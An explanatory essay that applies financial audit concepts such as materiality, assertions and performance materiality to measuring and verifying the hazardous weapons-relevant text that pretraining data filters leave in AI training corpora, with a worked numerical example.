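# Materiality and audit risk applied to hazardous text left in AI training data

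## What a data filter leaves behind and what a financial audit does

A large language model learns first from a pretraining corpus, a body of text often trillions of tokens long. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. Much of the corpus comes from the public web, and a small part of it could help someone make or use mass-casualty weapons. Many AI developers therefore filter the corpus before training, using keyword lists and classifiers to remove this hazardous text. Every filter misses some hazardous documents, and these are the residue.

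How much hazardous text can a filter acceptably leave behind, and how could an outsider confirm a developer's claims about it? Financial auditors face a similar problem when they give opinions on accounts with millions of entries, which they cannot check one by one and which almost certainly contain errors. Two of their concepts look useful here: materiality (how large an error must be before it could change a reader's decisions) and audit risk (the chance of approving accounts that contain such an error). No published work appears to apply these concepts in full to a training corpus.

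### Why developers filter, and why some text survives

A developer can also try to make a model safe after pretraining by teaching it to refuse certain requests or by "unlearning", which is further training intended to erase a subject. Neither method is very durable. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that a little retraining rapidly undoes unlearning, while a model that never saw the text resists retraining for longer. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, because the developer cannot recall the copies. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited stringent filtering to justify releasing weights. People outside the company then have a direct interest in whether the filter worked.

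Data filtering never works completely, partly because of cost. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested six kinds of classifier at Anthropic. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model. Accuracy on test documents was also a poor guide to performance on real ones. When they added the top-scoring classifier as a second check on the small one, the trained model's score on weapons-related questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in their tests.

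Much of the biology and chemistry that bears on weapons also bears on medicine, so even with a good classifier, a developer has to choose between leaving in some dangerous text and throwing out useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes this trade-off as inevitable. Most filters also judge whole documents, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that short unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless ones. They recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from stray phrases within them. A document-level filter can remove such passages only by discarding the good text around them, which adds up to a lot of lost text.

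### Recall, precision and prevalence

Three ratios describe a filter's work. Prevalence is the share of documents in a collection that are hazardous. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches. Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous. For example, a collection of 1,000 documents contains 10 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 50 documents, including 9 of the 10. Prevalence is then 1%, recall is 90%, precision is 18%, and one hazardous document remains.

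For a collection of *N* documents with prevalence *p* and recall *r*, the residue is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *r*).

Precision does not appear in the formula. It reflects how much useful text the filter removes along with the hazardous text, and developers can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires a count of the hazardous documents that the filter missed, and nobody has that count for a corpus of several hundred million documents. Researchers instead measure recall on a smaller collection with known labels and assume that the figure holds for the full corpus.

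### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

The best-documented open filter comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They filtered for biology text that is close to weapons-relevant knowledge but fairly harmless by itself, as a stand-in for dangerous text. They defined this text using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with a companion collection of 24,453 scientific papers. Their main corpus held 409,935,485 web documents with about 500 billion tokens in total, or roughly 1,220 tokens per document. A further 50 billion tokens of more specialised text followed in a late training phase called annealing.

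The filter begins with a keyword blocklist of 6,178 terms. To build it, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the papers and then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. Documents with fewer than two of the listed terms go straight into the corpus, as 91.58% of the web documents did. The rest go to a second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which estimates the probability that each document is hazardous and removes those above a threshold. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

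O'Brien and colleagues' "strong filter" removes everything the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Their "weak filter" uses the classifier on the annealing data only, which cuts the share removed there to 4.96%. These percentages depend heavily on the settings. Applying the classifier to the web documents too, and raising its threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, reduced the share of them removed to 0.94%. The classifier runs only on documents the blocklist has flagged, so at any threshold it can return documents to the corpus but cannot remove additional ones. The two stages together therefore cannot have higher recall than the blocklist alone.

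O'Brien and colleagues put the blocklist's recall at 98.0% on one test set and 98.2% on another, with precision of 58% and 44%. There is some reason to doubt the recall figures. The first set consists mostly of scientific papers and machine-made rewrites of them as lectures, exams and articles, and the blocklist's terms came from papers in the same collection. The second set adds web documents, but only ones that the blocklist had already flagged, so recall on those is 100% by construction. The published counts are consistent with this, since the second set has 1,027 more hazardous documents than the first and the blocklist catches about that many more. Neither set includes a hazardous web document that the blocklist had missed, so neither can be used to estimate how often the blocklist misses them.

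The precision figures don't apply directly to web text because between 36% and 43% of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web. In the project's own labels, Llama judged about 8,500 of some 75,000 flagged web documents to be hazardous, or 11%. If those documents are typical, precision on web text is roughly 11%, and flagged hazardous documents make up about 1% of the corpus (11% of the 8.42% that was flagged). The definition of hazardous used for this estimate is broad and includes a good deal of ordinary virology.

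The filter still had a clear effect on the models. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and tested them on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. They first dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The strong filter lowered the multiple-choice score from 43.0% to 35.4%. In a cloze version, where the researchers compare the probability the model gives to each answer without showing it the options together, the score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is about chance. The average over four tests of general ability fell from 56.1% to 55.5%. The remaining ten points above chance on the multiple-choice version could come from hazardous text left in the data, from inference based on the biology that the filter allowed, or from leftover cues in the options. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

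The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Filtering gave no such protection when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, so even removing all hazardous text from the training data would not stop a model from using hazardous text it finds through a search tool.

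Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got a smaller effect with a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons text. Their model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, losing a third of its margin over chance. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42% of its own model's margin on multiple choice and all of it on the cloze version. The comparison is loose because the models, corpora and question sets differ, but it suggests that "we filtered the data" can describe quite different outcomes.

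### What commercial developers have disclosed

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed several leading developers that had publicly mentioned filtering for harmful content, and wrote that none had given precise details of what it filtered, how, how much, or how it judged the result. OpenAI made one of the more specific statements that month. Fortune (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, quoted the model card for the company's open-weight model, which describes filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" with the CBRN filters already built for GPT-4o. This statement identifies the subject and the tool but gives no quantities.

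The disclosures of late 2026 are, if anything, vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU's AI Act, describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and classifiers. The summary gives no specifics on weapons text, amounts removed or error rates. The training data passage in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a data processing pipeline and specifies only the reduction of personal information. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".

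The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the scope of its filtering more openly. Beam's developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material, and they left detection tailored to individual harms to future training runs. A reader could easily have assumed that "safety filtering" covered weapons.

Chen and colleagues remain the most informative commercial source. They describe their classifiers, give the threshold they chose and report the effect on a trained model. But this was a research experiment, and they scored the classifiers on synthetic documents because they had no labelled real ones. An outsider could not use the figures in any of these disclosures to estimate how much hazardous text remains in a commercial model's corpus.

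### What a financial audit is

A company's shareholders and lenders are in a similar position. They need to know what the company earned and owes, but only insiders can see the books. The usual remedy is an independent audit. Management prepares the financial statements under published accounting rules and is responsible for their content. An auditor from an independent firm, with no financial stake in the company, tests those statements. Investors, banks and regulators then rely on the auditor's written opinion in making decisions.

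An auditor tests a company's accounts rather than redoing them. The auditor typically starts by studying the business and where its figures are most likely to be wrong, then looks at the company's own checks, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment, and finds out whether staff followed them through the year. The auditor also tests the figures directly, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance, counting stock in a warehouse, or tracing a selection of recorded sales back to delivery notes. If the tests turn up significant errors, the auditor asks management to correct them, and if management refuses, the audit opinion has to reflect the refusal.

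In a favourable opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair "in all material respects", which allows for errors too small to matter to a reader, including some the auditor knows about. The opinion offers a high level of assurance but not a guarantee, because somebody may have hidden a fraud well or the sample may have missed a bad invoice. Investors accept these limits because checking every entry would cost more than it is worth.

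In an audit of training data, the developer takes the place of management, the filter is one of its internal checks, and governments, business customers and the public rely on the auditor's opinion. The analogy is imperfect because a hazardous document that the filter missed leaves no second record. A sale usually leaves several records, such as an order, a delivery note and a bank receipt, so an auditor can often find an unrecorded sale by starting from one of them.

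### A running example

Suppose a developer trains a model on one trillion tokens. The developer and its results are hypothetical, but the average document length and the recall come from *Deep Ignorance*. At about 1,220 tokens per document, the corpus has 820 million documents. Assume 0.1% of them are hazardous. This is lower than the 1% estimated above because the developer counts only text useful for making or using mass-casualty weapons.

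| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 820,000,000 |
| Hazardous documents (0.1%) | 820,000 |
| Caught by the filter (98% recall) | 803,600 |
| Residue | 16,400 |

The filter leaves behind one hazardous document for every 50,000 documents in the original corpus, or about 20 million tokens of hazardous text. If it removed 8.42% of all documents, as the strong filter did, it would discard about 69 million to catch 803,600 hazardous ones, a precision of just over 1%.

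The developer knows how many documents its filter removed but can only estimate how many hazardous ones remain. The figure of 16,400 depends on estimates of the filter's recall and the prevalence of hazardous text. If recall on real web text is 90% instead of 98%, 82,000 hazardous documents remain. If recall is 98% but prevalence is 1% instead of 0.1%, 164,000 remain.

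## The claim an auditor would test

A financial auditor gives an opinion on a company's report, not on its performance, so a company that lost a billion pounds can get a clean opinion if it reports the loss correctly. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that studied how to hold AI developers to account, describes financial audits as reviews of claims that management has certified. An audit of a training corpus would also need a claim from the developer, and the wording of that claim would determine what counts as an error.

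### The parts of an engagement

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, reproduced in full by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2022), is the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial accounts. It requires at least three parties: a responsible party (here the developer), a practitioner (the auditor) and the intended users.

The standard distinguishes the underlying subject matter (the filtered corpus) from the "subject matter information", which is what the developer states about it. Criteria are the benchmarks the developer applies to the corpus to produce that statement, and here they would include a definition of hazardous text and rules for counting it. A misstatement is a difference between what the developer states and what it would have stated had it applied the criteria properly.

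The developer would usually measure the corpus and the auditor would check the measurement. ISAE 3000 also allows a "direct" engagement, in which the auditor measures the corpus and publishes the result. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) prefer to leave the testing to the audited company, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the independence to judge them.

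### What the developer asserts

When managers present accounts as fair, they are making several smaller claims at once, which auditors call assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, sorts them into five categories. One of these, rights and obligations, concerns who owns an asset or owes a debt and has little bearing on hazardous text. Auditors also commonly treat accuracy and cut-off as assertions of their own, and the PCAOB permits other lists as long as they are good enough to identify the ways in which the accounts could be wrong. An auditor of training data could therefore use something like this:

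| Assertion | In a company's accounts | In a statement about a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Recorded assets exist and recorded sales took place | The filter ran, and the documents reported as removed are absent from the training data |
| Completeness | The accounts leave out nothing that belongs in them | The statement covers every source the model trained on, and the residue count leaves out no hazardous document |
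| Accuracy and valuation | The amounts are right | The reported recall, removal rate and residue follow correctly from the labels |
| Cut-off | Each sale appears in the right year | The version of the corpus that went through the filter is the version used for training |
| Presentation and disclosure | Items have the right headings and explanations | The statement gives the definition of hazardous text and the filter's real scope |

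Completeness is likely to be the hardest claim to test, because the auditor has to look for hazardous documents that aren't on any list. To test existence, the auditor can take a list of removed documents and search the training data for them.

Cut-off errors could also be large. Suppose the developer in the running example filters its trillion tokens properly, then adds 10 billion unfiltered tokens late in training. That is about 8.2 million documents, of which 8,200 are hazardous if prevalence is again 0.1%. Adding this 1% to the corpus raises the residue by half, from 16,400 to 24,600 documents.

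### Tolerated residue and materiality

The tolerated residue is a limit on hazard. A legislature, a standards body or the developer has to set it according to how dangerous the surviving text is. Materiality concerns errors in a statement, which under ISAE 3000 are material if they could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the statement's users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes verifying that a developer's claim is true from evaluating the developer's systems against a standard. Materiality belongs to verification, and a tolerated residue is one standard an evaluation might use.

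The number of hazardous documents users would tolerate is easy to confuse with the size of misstatement that would mislead them, because the two are the same when a developer claims to have removed all hazardous text. Every remaining hazardous document is then a misstatement. A user who would accept 20,000 hazardous documents has no reason to act differently on learning that there are 16,400.

When a developer reports how many hazardous documents remain, the misstatement is the difference between that figure and the true one. Suppose it reports 16,400. If recall was really 90% and 82,000 remain, the misstatement is 65,600. If the true figure is 16,400, there is no misstatement, although 16,400 may still be far too many.

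A limit can still affect what is material, because users care about which side of it the developer is on. Suppose the true residue is 18,000 and the developer reports 16,400. The error of 1,600 probably changes nobody's mind if the limit is 20,000, but it hides a breach if the limit is 17,000. ISAE 3000 tells auditors to consider whether a misstatement affects compliance with the law and whether a result deviates from a threshold. In one of its examples, the criteria permit a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%. The test has found no breach, but the auditor may need to do more work because the result is so close to the limit.

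The developer in the running example claims to have removed all hazardous text. Taken literally, the claim is false because 16,400 pieces of hazardous text remain. Each is a misstatement, but the auditor still has to decide whether together they are material.

### Four harder cases

Some claims are too vague to test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes part of the developers' safety work as "pretraining data filtering for harmful content". That description would fit a filter that removed ten harmful documents or one that removed 800,000. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says a rule is probably too vague to serve as criteria if two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as properly prepared under it. Its remedy is for management to write a "basis of preparation" explaining how it applied the rule. For a corpus,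 this would give the definition of hazardous text, the unit of counting and the data covered. If the developer will not supply suitable criteria, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to decline the work unless the law requires the auditor to accept it.

A stated maximum is easier to handle. If the developer states that at most 10,000 hazardous documents remain and there are 16,400, the statement is off by 6,400. The error is very likely material, since anyone who relies on a maximum wants to know if the corpus exceeds it. The developer could correct the statement by changing the number to 16,400, but the corpus would be just as hazardous as before. If 10,000 was also a legal limit, the developer would have admitted to breaking it. Similarly, a company that discloses a breach of its loan terms may have accurate accounts, but it is still in breach.

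A developer could also honestly report a very large residue, such as an estimated 164,000 hazardous documents, and the auditor should give a clean opinion if the estimate is sound. The disclosure is still useful because a customer can then decline to buy the model and a regulator can decide to intervene. But some readers will mistake a clean opinion for a safety certificate. New York City's law on automated hiring tools has a similar gap. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out bias audits under it, point out that a tool does not have to pass its audit to comply. An employer needs only a recent audit and a published summary of the results.

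The last case is text that experts reclassify as hazardous after training. Suppose they decide a year later that a technique described in 50,000 surviving documents belongs under the definition. The residue rises from 16,400 to 66,400, although the corpus has not changed. If the developer's statement referred to the definition in force at the time, it was correct when made, unless labellers had misapplied that definition to those documents. Either way, users should stop relying on the old opinion to judge the present hazard. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The version of the definition could be one of those assumptions.

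### What to count

So far the running example has used "hazardous document" as if everyone agreed on its meaning. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors could apply them in similar circumstances with reasonably consistent results, and it may be hard to define hazardous text that reliably.

The unit of account alone can change the result greatly. The running example counts documents, but a document may be hazardous because of a single paragraph. If each of the 16,400 surviving documents contains one hazardous passage of 100 tokens, the hazardous text totals 1.64 million tokens, compared with 20 million if whole documents count. Counting facts could make a bigger difference. If a filter catches 99 of 100 documents that all contain the same dangerous fact, its recall is 99% by document but zero by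 fact, because the fact is still in the corpus.

Rathi and Radford provide some evidence that documents are too coarse a unit. They compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After document filtering, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. After token filtering, they did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. The two methods used different classifiers, so the unit may not explain the whole gap. Still, the document-filtered models probably learned some medicine from passages inside documents that the filter had kept.

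Documents are a practical unit because developers already store and filter text as documents. Counting dangerous facts would come closer to what users worry about, but it would require a list of those facts and a way to recognise each one in any wording. The developer has to state which unit it uses, and anyone who sets a limit on how much hazardous content may remain has to use the same one.

### Who labels, and what happens when they disagree

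Somebody also has to decide which documents meet the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context, so even a careful definition leaves room for judgement. The developer's own staff know the data best but have an interest in a low count. Under ISAE 3000, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria, which is an argument for involving governments or outside experts in writing the definition.

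Few figures appear to have been published on how often experts agree about weapons-relevant training documents, but some exist for related subjects. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), three annotators sorted material into bands by dual-use cyber risk. Pairs of annotators chose the same band 52.5% of the time and were within one band of each other 86.8% of the time. That might be good enough for a rough ranking, but an audit requires a yes or no for each document, and many documents will fall near the cutoff.

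In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 web sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.46, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72%. The study's filters targeted abusive and sexual language, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so experts using a precise definition of weapons text might agree more often.

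They would have to do a lot better, because hazardous documents are so rare. If two labellers disagreed about only 0.1% of the 820 million documents in the running example, they would disagree about 820,000, which is as many as the developer thinks were hazardous in the first place.

The criteria therefore need a rule for disagreements, and that rule can largely determine the result. In an experiment with images, one judge flagged 1.2% of a pool, while 14.7% were flagged by at least one of four judges. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of how much AI models help people with weapons-related tasks, specified in advance that an adjudicator would step in when two experts' scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30% on an estimate of likelihood. A developer could adopt a similar rule or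 report two counts, one for documents that most labellers flagged and one for documents that any labeller flagged.

### Harmless documents that are hazardous together

Even perfect agreement about each document would not guarantee that a corpus is free of dangerous knowledge. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, although the fine-tuning data never named Paris. Dangerous knowledge could in principle be scattered across a corpus in the same way, and a labeller who read one document at a time would pass every piece.

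It is unclear how far this happens with anything as complicated as weapons knowledge. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models struggled to reason from several separately learned statements, especially when they had to chain them together. It also cites evidence that accuracy on a related kind of reasoning rises with model size. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so the difficulty it reports is fairly weak reassurance.

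An auditor needs criteria that are complete and can be applied consistently, and here those requirements conflict. Defining hazard one document at a time is easier to apply consistently but omits combinations of documents, which users might care about. Including combinations would make the definition more complete, but no labeller could apply it consistently to 820 million documents. It is probably better to define hazard document by document and state that the count excludes combinations. ISAE 3000 allows an engagement to cover one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the auditor may have to make clear in the report that the engagement doesn't cover the rest. Tests of the trained model would have to cover the remaining risk.

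### Auditing without agreed criteria

In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that AI auditors should use the existing assurance framework rather than design a new one. Brown founded BABL AI, which sells audits of AI systems, and so has a commercial interest in the question. Brown reasons that the logic of an audit lies in the relationship between a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion, which is the same for a balance sheet and a hiring algorithm. Brown's main precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms they use to recommend and moderate content. The European Commission based its audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance, the level that a full financial audit gives.

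One objection is that people who filter hazardous text lack the agreed criteria that accountants have. NTIA explains that the US securities regulator recognises the accounting standards of a single private body, which lets investors compare public companies. Two AI developers could each report 16,400 hazardous documents but have very different corpora, because each used its own definition. Lam and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with fairness, where experts disagree about the right mathematical definition. They also worry that companies will shape the standards to suit themselves.

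Brown accepts much of this. Brown reports that auditors of online platforms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But they had few criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each audit firm had to build its own from the text of the law. Brown concludes that the lack of criteria is the main obstacle and that no one can audit the claim "the system is fair". The claim "we filtered hazardous data" can't be audited either, because it also lacks criteria.

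A reasonable reply to the objection is that accounting didn't start with agreed criteria either. One accounting firm told NTIA that the American system was "a child of crisis", with reporting and audit requirements that followed the crash of 1929 and stricter duties that followed the collapse of Enron in the early 2000s. ISAE 3000 also lets a developer and an auditor use criteria written for a single engagement, provided they are suitable.

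Labellers can improve with practice, too. For *ReasoningShield* (2025), a project on detecting harmful content in the reasoning of AI models, three experts used a written manual to label 50 trial samples. Their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.80 after they discussed their differences, though some of that gain may reflect the discussion of those particular samples and not a better grasp of the manual. Brown also raises the difficulty that an AI system's outputs vary from run to run. A training corpus avoids this because its files are fixed once training is over.

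The reply is convincing for an opinion on one developer's claim under one stated definition. It is less useful for comparing developers, who would all need to use the same definition. Users also need access to the criteria to understand the claim, but a detailed definition of weapons-relevant text could itself point readers towards dangerous material, a problem accountants seldom face. ISAE 3000 allows criteria that only some users can see, as long as the auditor alerts readers to this. A government could then read the full definition while the public saw a summary, but the public could not check the central term of the opinion it was relying on.

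## Setting a materiality threshold

Once a developer and an auditor have agreed on what counts as hazardous text, the auditor must decide how wrong the developer's statement can be before the error matters. Auditors set this threshold at the start of an engagement, because it determines how much testing they do, and revisit it at the end in light of the errors they found.

### What auditors mean by "material"

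*International Standard on Auditing 320* (ISA 320) leaves the definition of materiality to accounting rules and summarises what those rules have in common. Misstatements are material if, alone or together, they "could reasonably be expected to influence" users' economic decisions. ISAE 3000 uses the same test but does not limit it to economic decisions. An error can be material because of its size or its nature. The auditor considers the needs of users as a group and disregards the effect on any particular individual. The IAASB, the board that writes the international standards, plans to start revising ISA 320 in 2027 and finish in 2029 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

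The American definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* builds on this test. The international wording, "could reasonably be expected", looks like a lower bar than "substantial likelihood", so an error might be material under the international definition but not the American one. Under either definition, materiality depends on what readers would do, which an auditor cannot learn from the accounts alone.

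### From a percentage to a working figure

Auditors usually start with a percentage of a benchmark. ISA 320 gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation. It allows higher or lower percentages where circumstances justify them.

Suppose a manufacturer expects a pre-tax profit of £40 million on revenue of £500 million. Materiality would be £2 million at 5% of profit, or £5 million at 1% of revenue. The auditor picks profit because investors in a profitable company tend to focus on it. If profits were volatile, the auditor might use revenue instead.

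The auditor then sets a lower figure, called performance materiality, for planning the tests. An auditor who looked only for single errors above £2 million could miss ten errors of £300,000, totalling £3 million, and would leave no room for errors that the tests fail to find. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), the British version of the standard, uses the term "aggregation risk" for the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed materiality. Performance materiality reduces this risk to an acceptable level. The PCAOB's equivalent is "tolerable misstatement". Neither standard gives a formula, but audit firms often use between 50% and 75% of materiality, and choose a figure near the bottom of that range if earlier audits found many errors. At 75%, the manufacturer's performance materiality is £1.5 million.

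There is also a level below which the auditor can ignore errors altogether. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), or ISA 450, requires the auditor to list every misstatement except those that are "clearly trivial". This is a much stricter test than "not material". An error is clearly trivial only if it is inconsequential in size, nature and circumstances, and if there is any doubt it goes on the list. ISA 450 gives no percentage for this level either, but many firms use about 5% of materiality, which would be £100,000.

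Suppose the auditor finds £900,000 of sales recorded a year early, a warranty provision that is £400,000 too low and a £60,000 invoice recorded in the wrong year. The auditor can probably ignore the invoice. The other two errors overstate profit by £1.3 million, and the auditor has to ask management to correct both, even though they are below materiality. If management refuses, undetected errors of only £700,000 would bring the total up to materiality, so the auditor may need to do more testing before giving a clean opinion.

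The threshold can also change. If the year's profit turns out to be £24 million, a 5% threshold falls to £1.2 million, and the same £1.3 million of errors is now probably material. ISA 450 requires auditors to check whether the threshold still suits the actual results before they evaluate the errors that management has left uncorrected.

### Small errors that matter

In the 1990s some American companies took advantage of the 5% rule of thumb. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that they "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse the errors as too small to matter (quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*). Levitt asked the SEC's staff for guidance, and they responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99) in 1999.

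The bulletin describes a company that has overstated its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor conclude that this is immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC's staff accepted 5% as a first step but rejected this reasoning, writing that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". An error below 5% could well be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, makes the company appear to comply with a regulation or loan agreement, increases managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction. ISA 450 has a similar list.

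Most of these circumstances have counterparts in training data. An error of 500 documents could hide a breach of a legal limit, or hide that the filter had become worse since the developer's previous model. It could also let executives approve a release that the company's own safety policy would have blocked.

SAB 99 also lists whether an item can be measured precisely as a factor in materiality, and cites accounting guidance under which a larger error may be acceptable in an item that nobody can measure precisely. This makes sense for the cost of a pending lawsuit, for example, but it would be a bad rule for hazardous text because the developer with the worst measurements would get the most generous threshold. It seems better to base materiality on what users would do, and to treat imprecise measurement as a weakness in the evidence.

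The Supreme Court took a similar approach to safety reports in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Investors sued Matrixx over a cold remedy that they said brought in about 70% of its sales. They alleged that the company knew of reports that users had lost their sense of smell, including ten patients seen by one doctor, and did not disclose them. Matrixx argued that the investors also had to allege a statistically significant number of cases. The Court disagreed 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog, and concluded that the materiality of such reports "cannot be reduced to a bright-line rule".

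This is probably the closest securities law comes to the problem of surviving hazardous documents, since it also involves a small number of items that could point to serious harm. But the Court added that in many cases reasonable investors would not consider such reports material. The decision supports looking at what each document contains, and reading it as making every surviving document material would be a stretch.

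### Whose decisions count

Financial materiality depends on the decisions of investors and lenders. A statement about hazardous text has different readers, and ISA 320 gives some guidance on a comparable case, the audit of public bodies. Legislators and regulators are often the main users of a public body's accounts and may use them for decisions that are not economic, and the law influences what is material. The IPSASB, which sets accounting standards for the public sector, is now consulting on fuller guidance in its *Exposure Draft (ED) 97, IPSAS Practice Statement, Making Materiality Judgments* (2026).

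Governments, business customers and the public would use a statement about training data for very different decisions. A security agency deciding whether to oppose the release of downloadable weights might change its mind on learning that 500 hazardous documents remained in the data, while a company buying a coding assistant might not change its mind over 50,000. ISA 320's advice to consider the common needs of users as a group isn't much help when those needs differ this widely.

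The engagement terms could name the main users and the decisions they face, and the auditor could base the threshold on the most sensitive of those decisions. An error too small to affect the security agency's decision is probably too small to affect the software buyer's. The auditor would have to ask the agency what number would change its decision. The agency may well not know, because hardly anyone has made decisions based on a count of surviving documents, as investors have done with profit figures for decades.

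ISA 320 also lets auditors assume that users know the subject reasonably well and understand that audited accounts are correct only to a level of materiality. This assumption is fair for a bank's credit department but less so for a member of the public, who is unlikely to realize that a developer's claim to have "removed hazardous text" allows for a couple of thousand pieces to remain. The auditor's report should therefore state the threshold.

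### A benchmark without a profit figure

A corpus has no profit, so the auditor needs something else to measure errors against. The table below applies the familiar 5% to three candidates from the running example.

| Benchmark | Documents | 5% of benchmark | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 820,000,000 | 41,000,000 | The threshold is fifty times the number of hazardous documents that existed before filtering |
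| Hazardous documents before filtering | 820,000 | 41,000 | A developer that starts with more hazardous text gets a looser threshold |
| Reported residue | 16,400 | 820 | The threshold is zero for a developer that claims to have removed everything |

A smaller percentage would correct the size of the first two thresholds, but they would still grow with the corpus. If materiality were 0.001% of the corpus, a developer could double the threshold by adding 820 million harmless documents, without removing any hazardous ones.

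The threshold can instead be an absolute number. Suppose the developer, the auditor and a security agency agree on 2,000 surviving documents, a figure invented here for illustration, because the agency would demand further safeguards if it knew that more had survived. Since the developer claims to have removed all hazardous text, the threshold is also a limit on how many hazardous documents can remain. Performance materiality, at 75% of the threshold, is 1,500 documents.

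To meet the threshold, the filter's recall *r* has to satisfy

820,000 × (1 − *r*) ≤ 2,000,

which means that *r* must be at least 99.76%. The developer's filter has a recall of 98%. That sounds close, but a 98% filter misses one hazardous document in 50 and the threshold allows it to miss only one in 410. The actual residue of 16,400 is more than eight times materiality. To get down to performance materiality, the filter would need a recall of about 99.82%.

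The required recall depends heavily on prevalence:

| Prevalence | Hazardous documents before filtering | Residue at 98% recall | Recall needed to leave 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82,000 | 1,640 | 97.56% |
| 0.1% | 820,000 | 16,400 | 99.76% |
| 1% | 8,200,000 | 164,000 | 99.98% |

The same filter passes in the first row and fails by a wide margin in the third. Prevalence depends on the definition of hazardous text, so a developer that cannot improve its filter could still pass by narrowing the definition. An agreed threshold is therefore of very little use unless the parties also agree on a fixed definition.

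If the developer instead reported an estimated residue of 16,400, materiality of 2,000 would apply to the error in that estimate. The statement would be materially wrong if the true figure was above 18,400 or below 14,400, though most users would worry only about the upper limit. To keep the error within 2,000, the developer would have to know its filter's recall to within about a quarter of a percentage point, assuming it knew the prevalence exactly.

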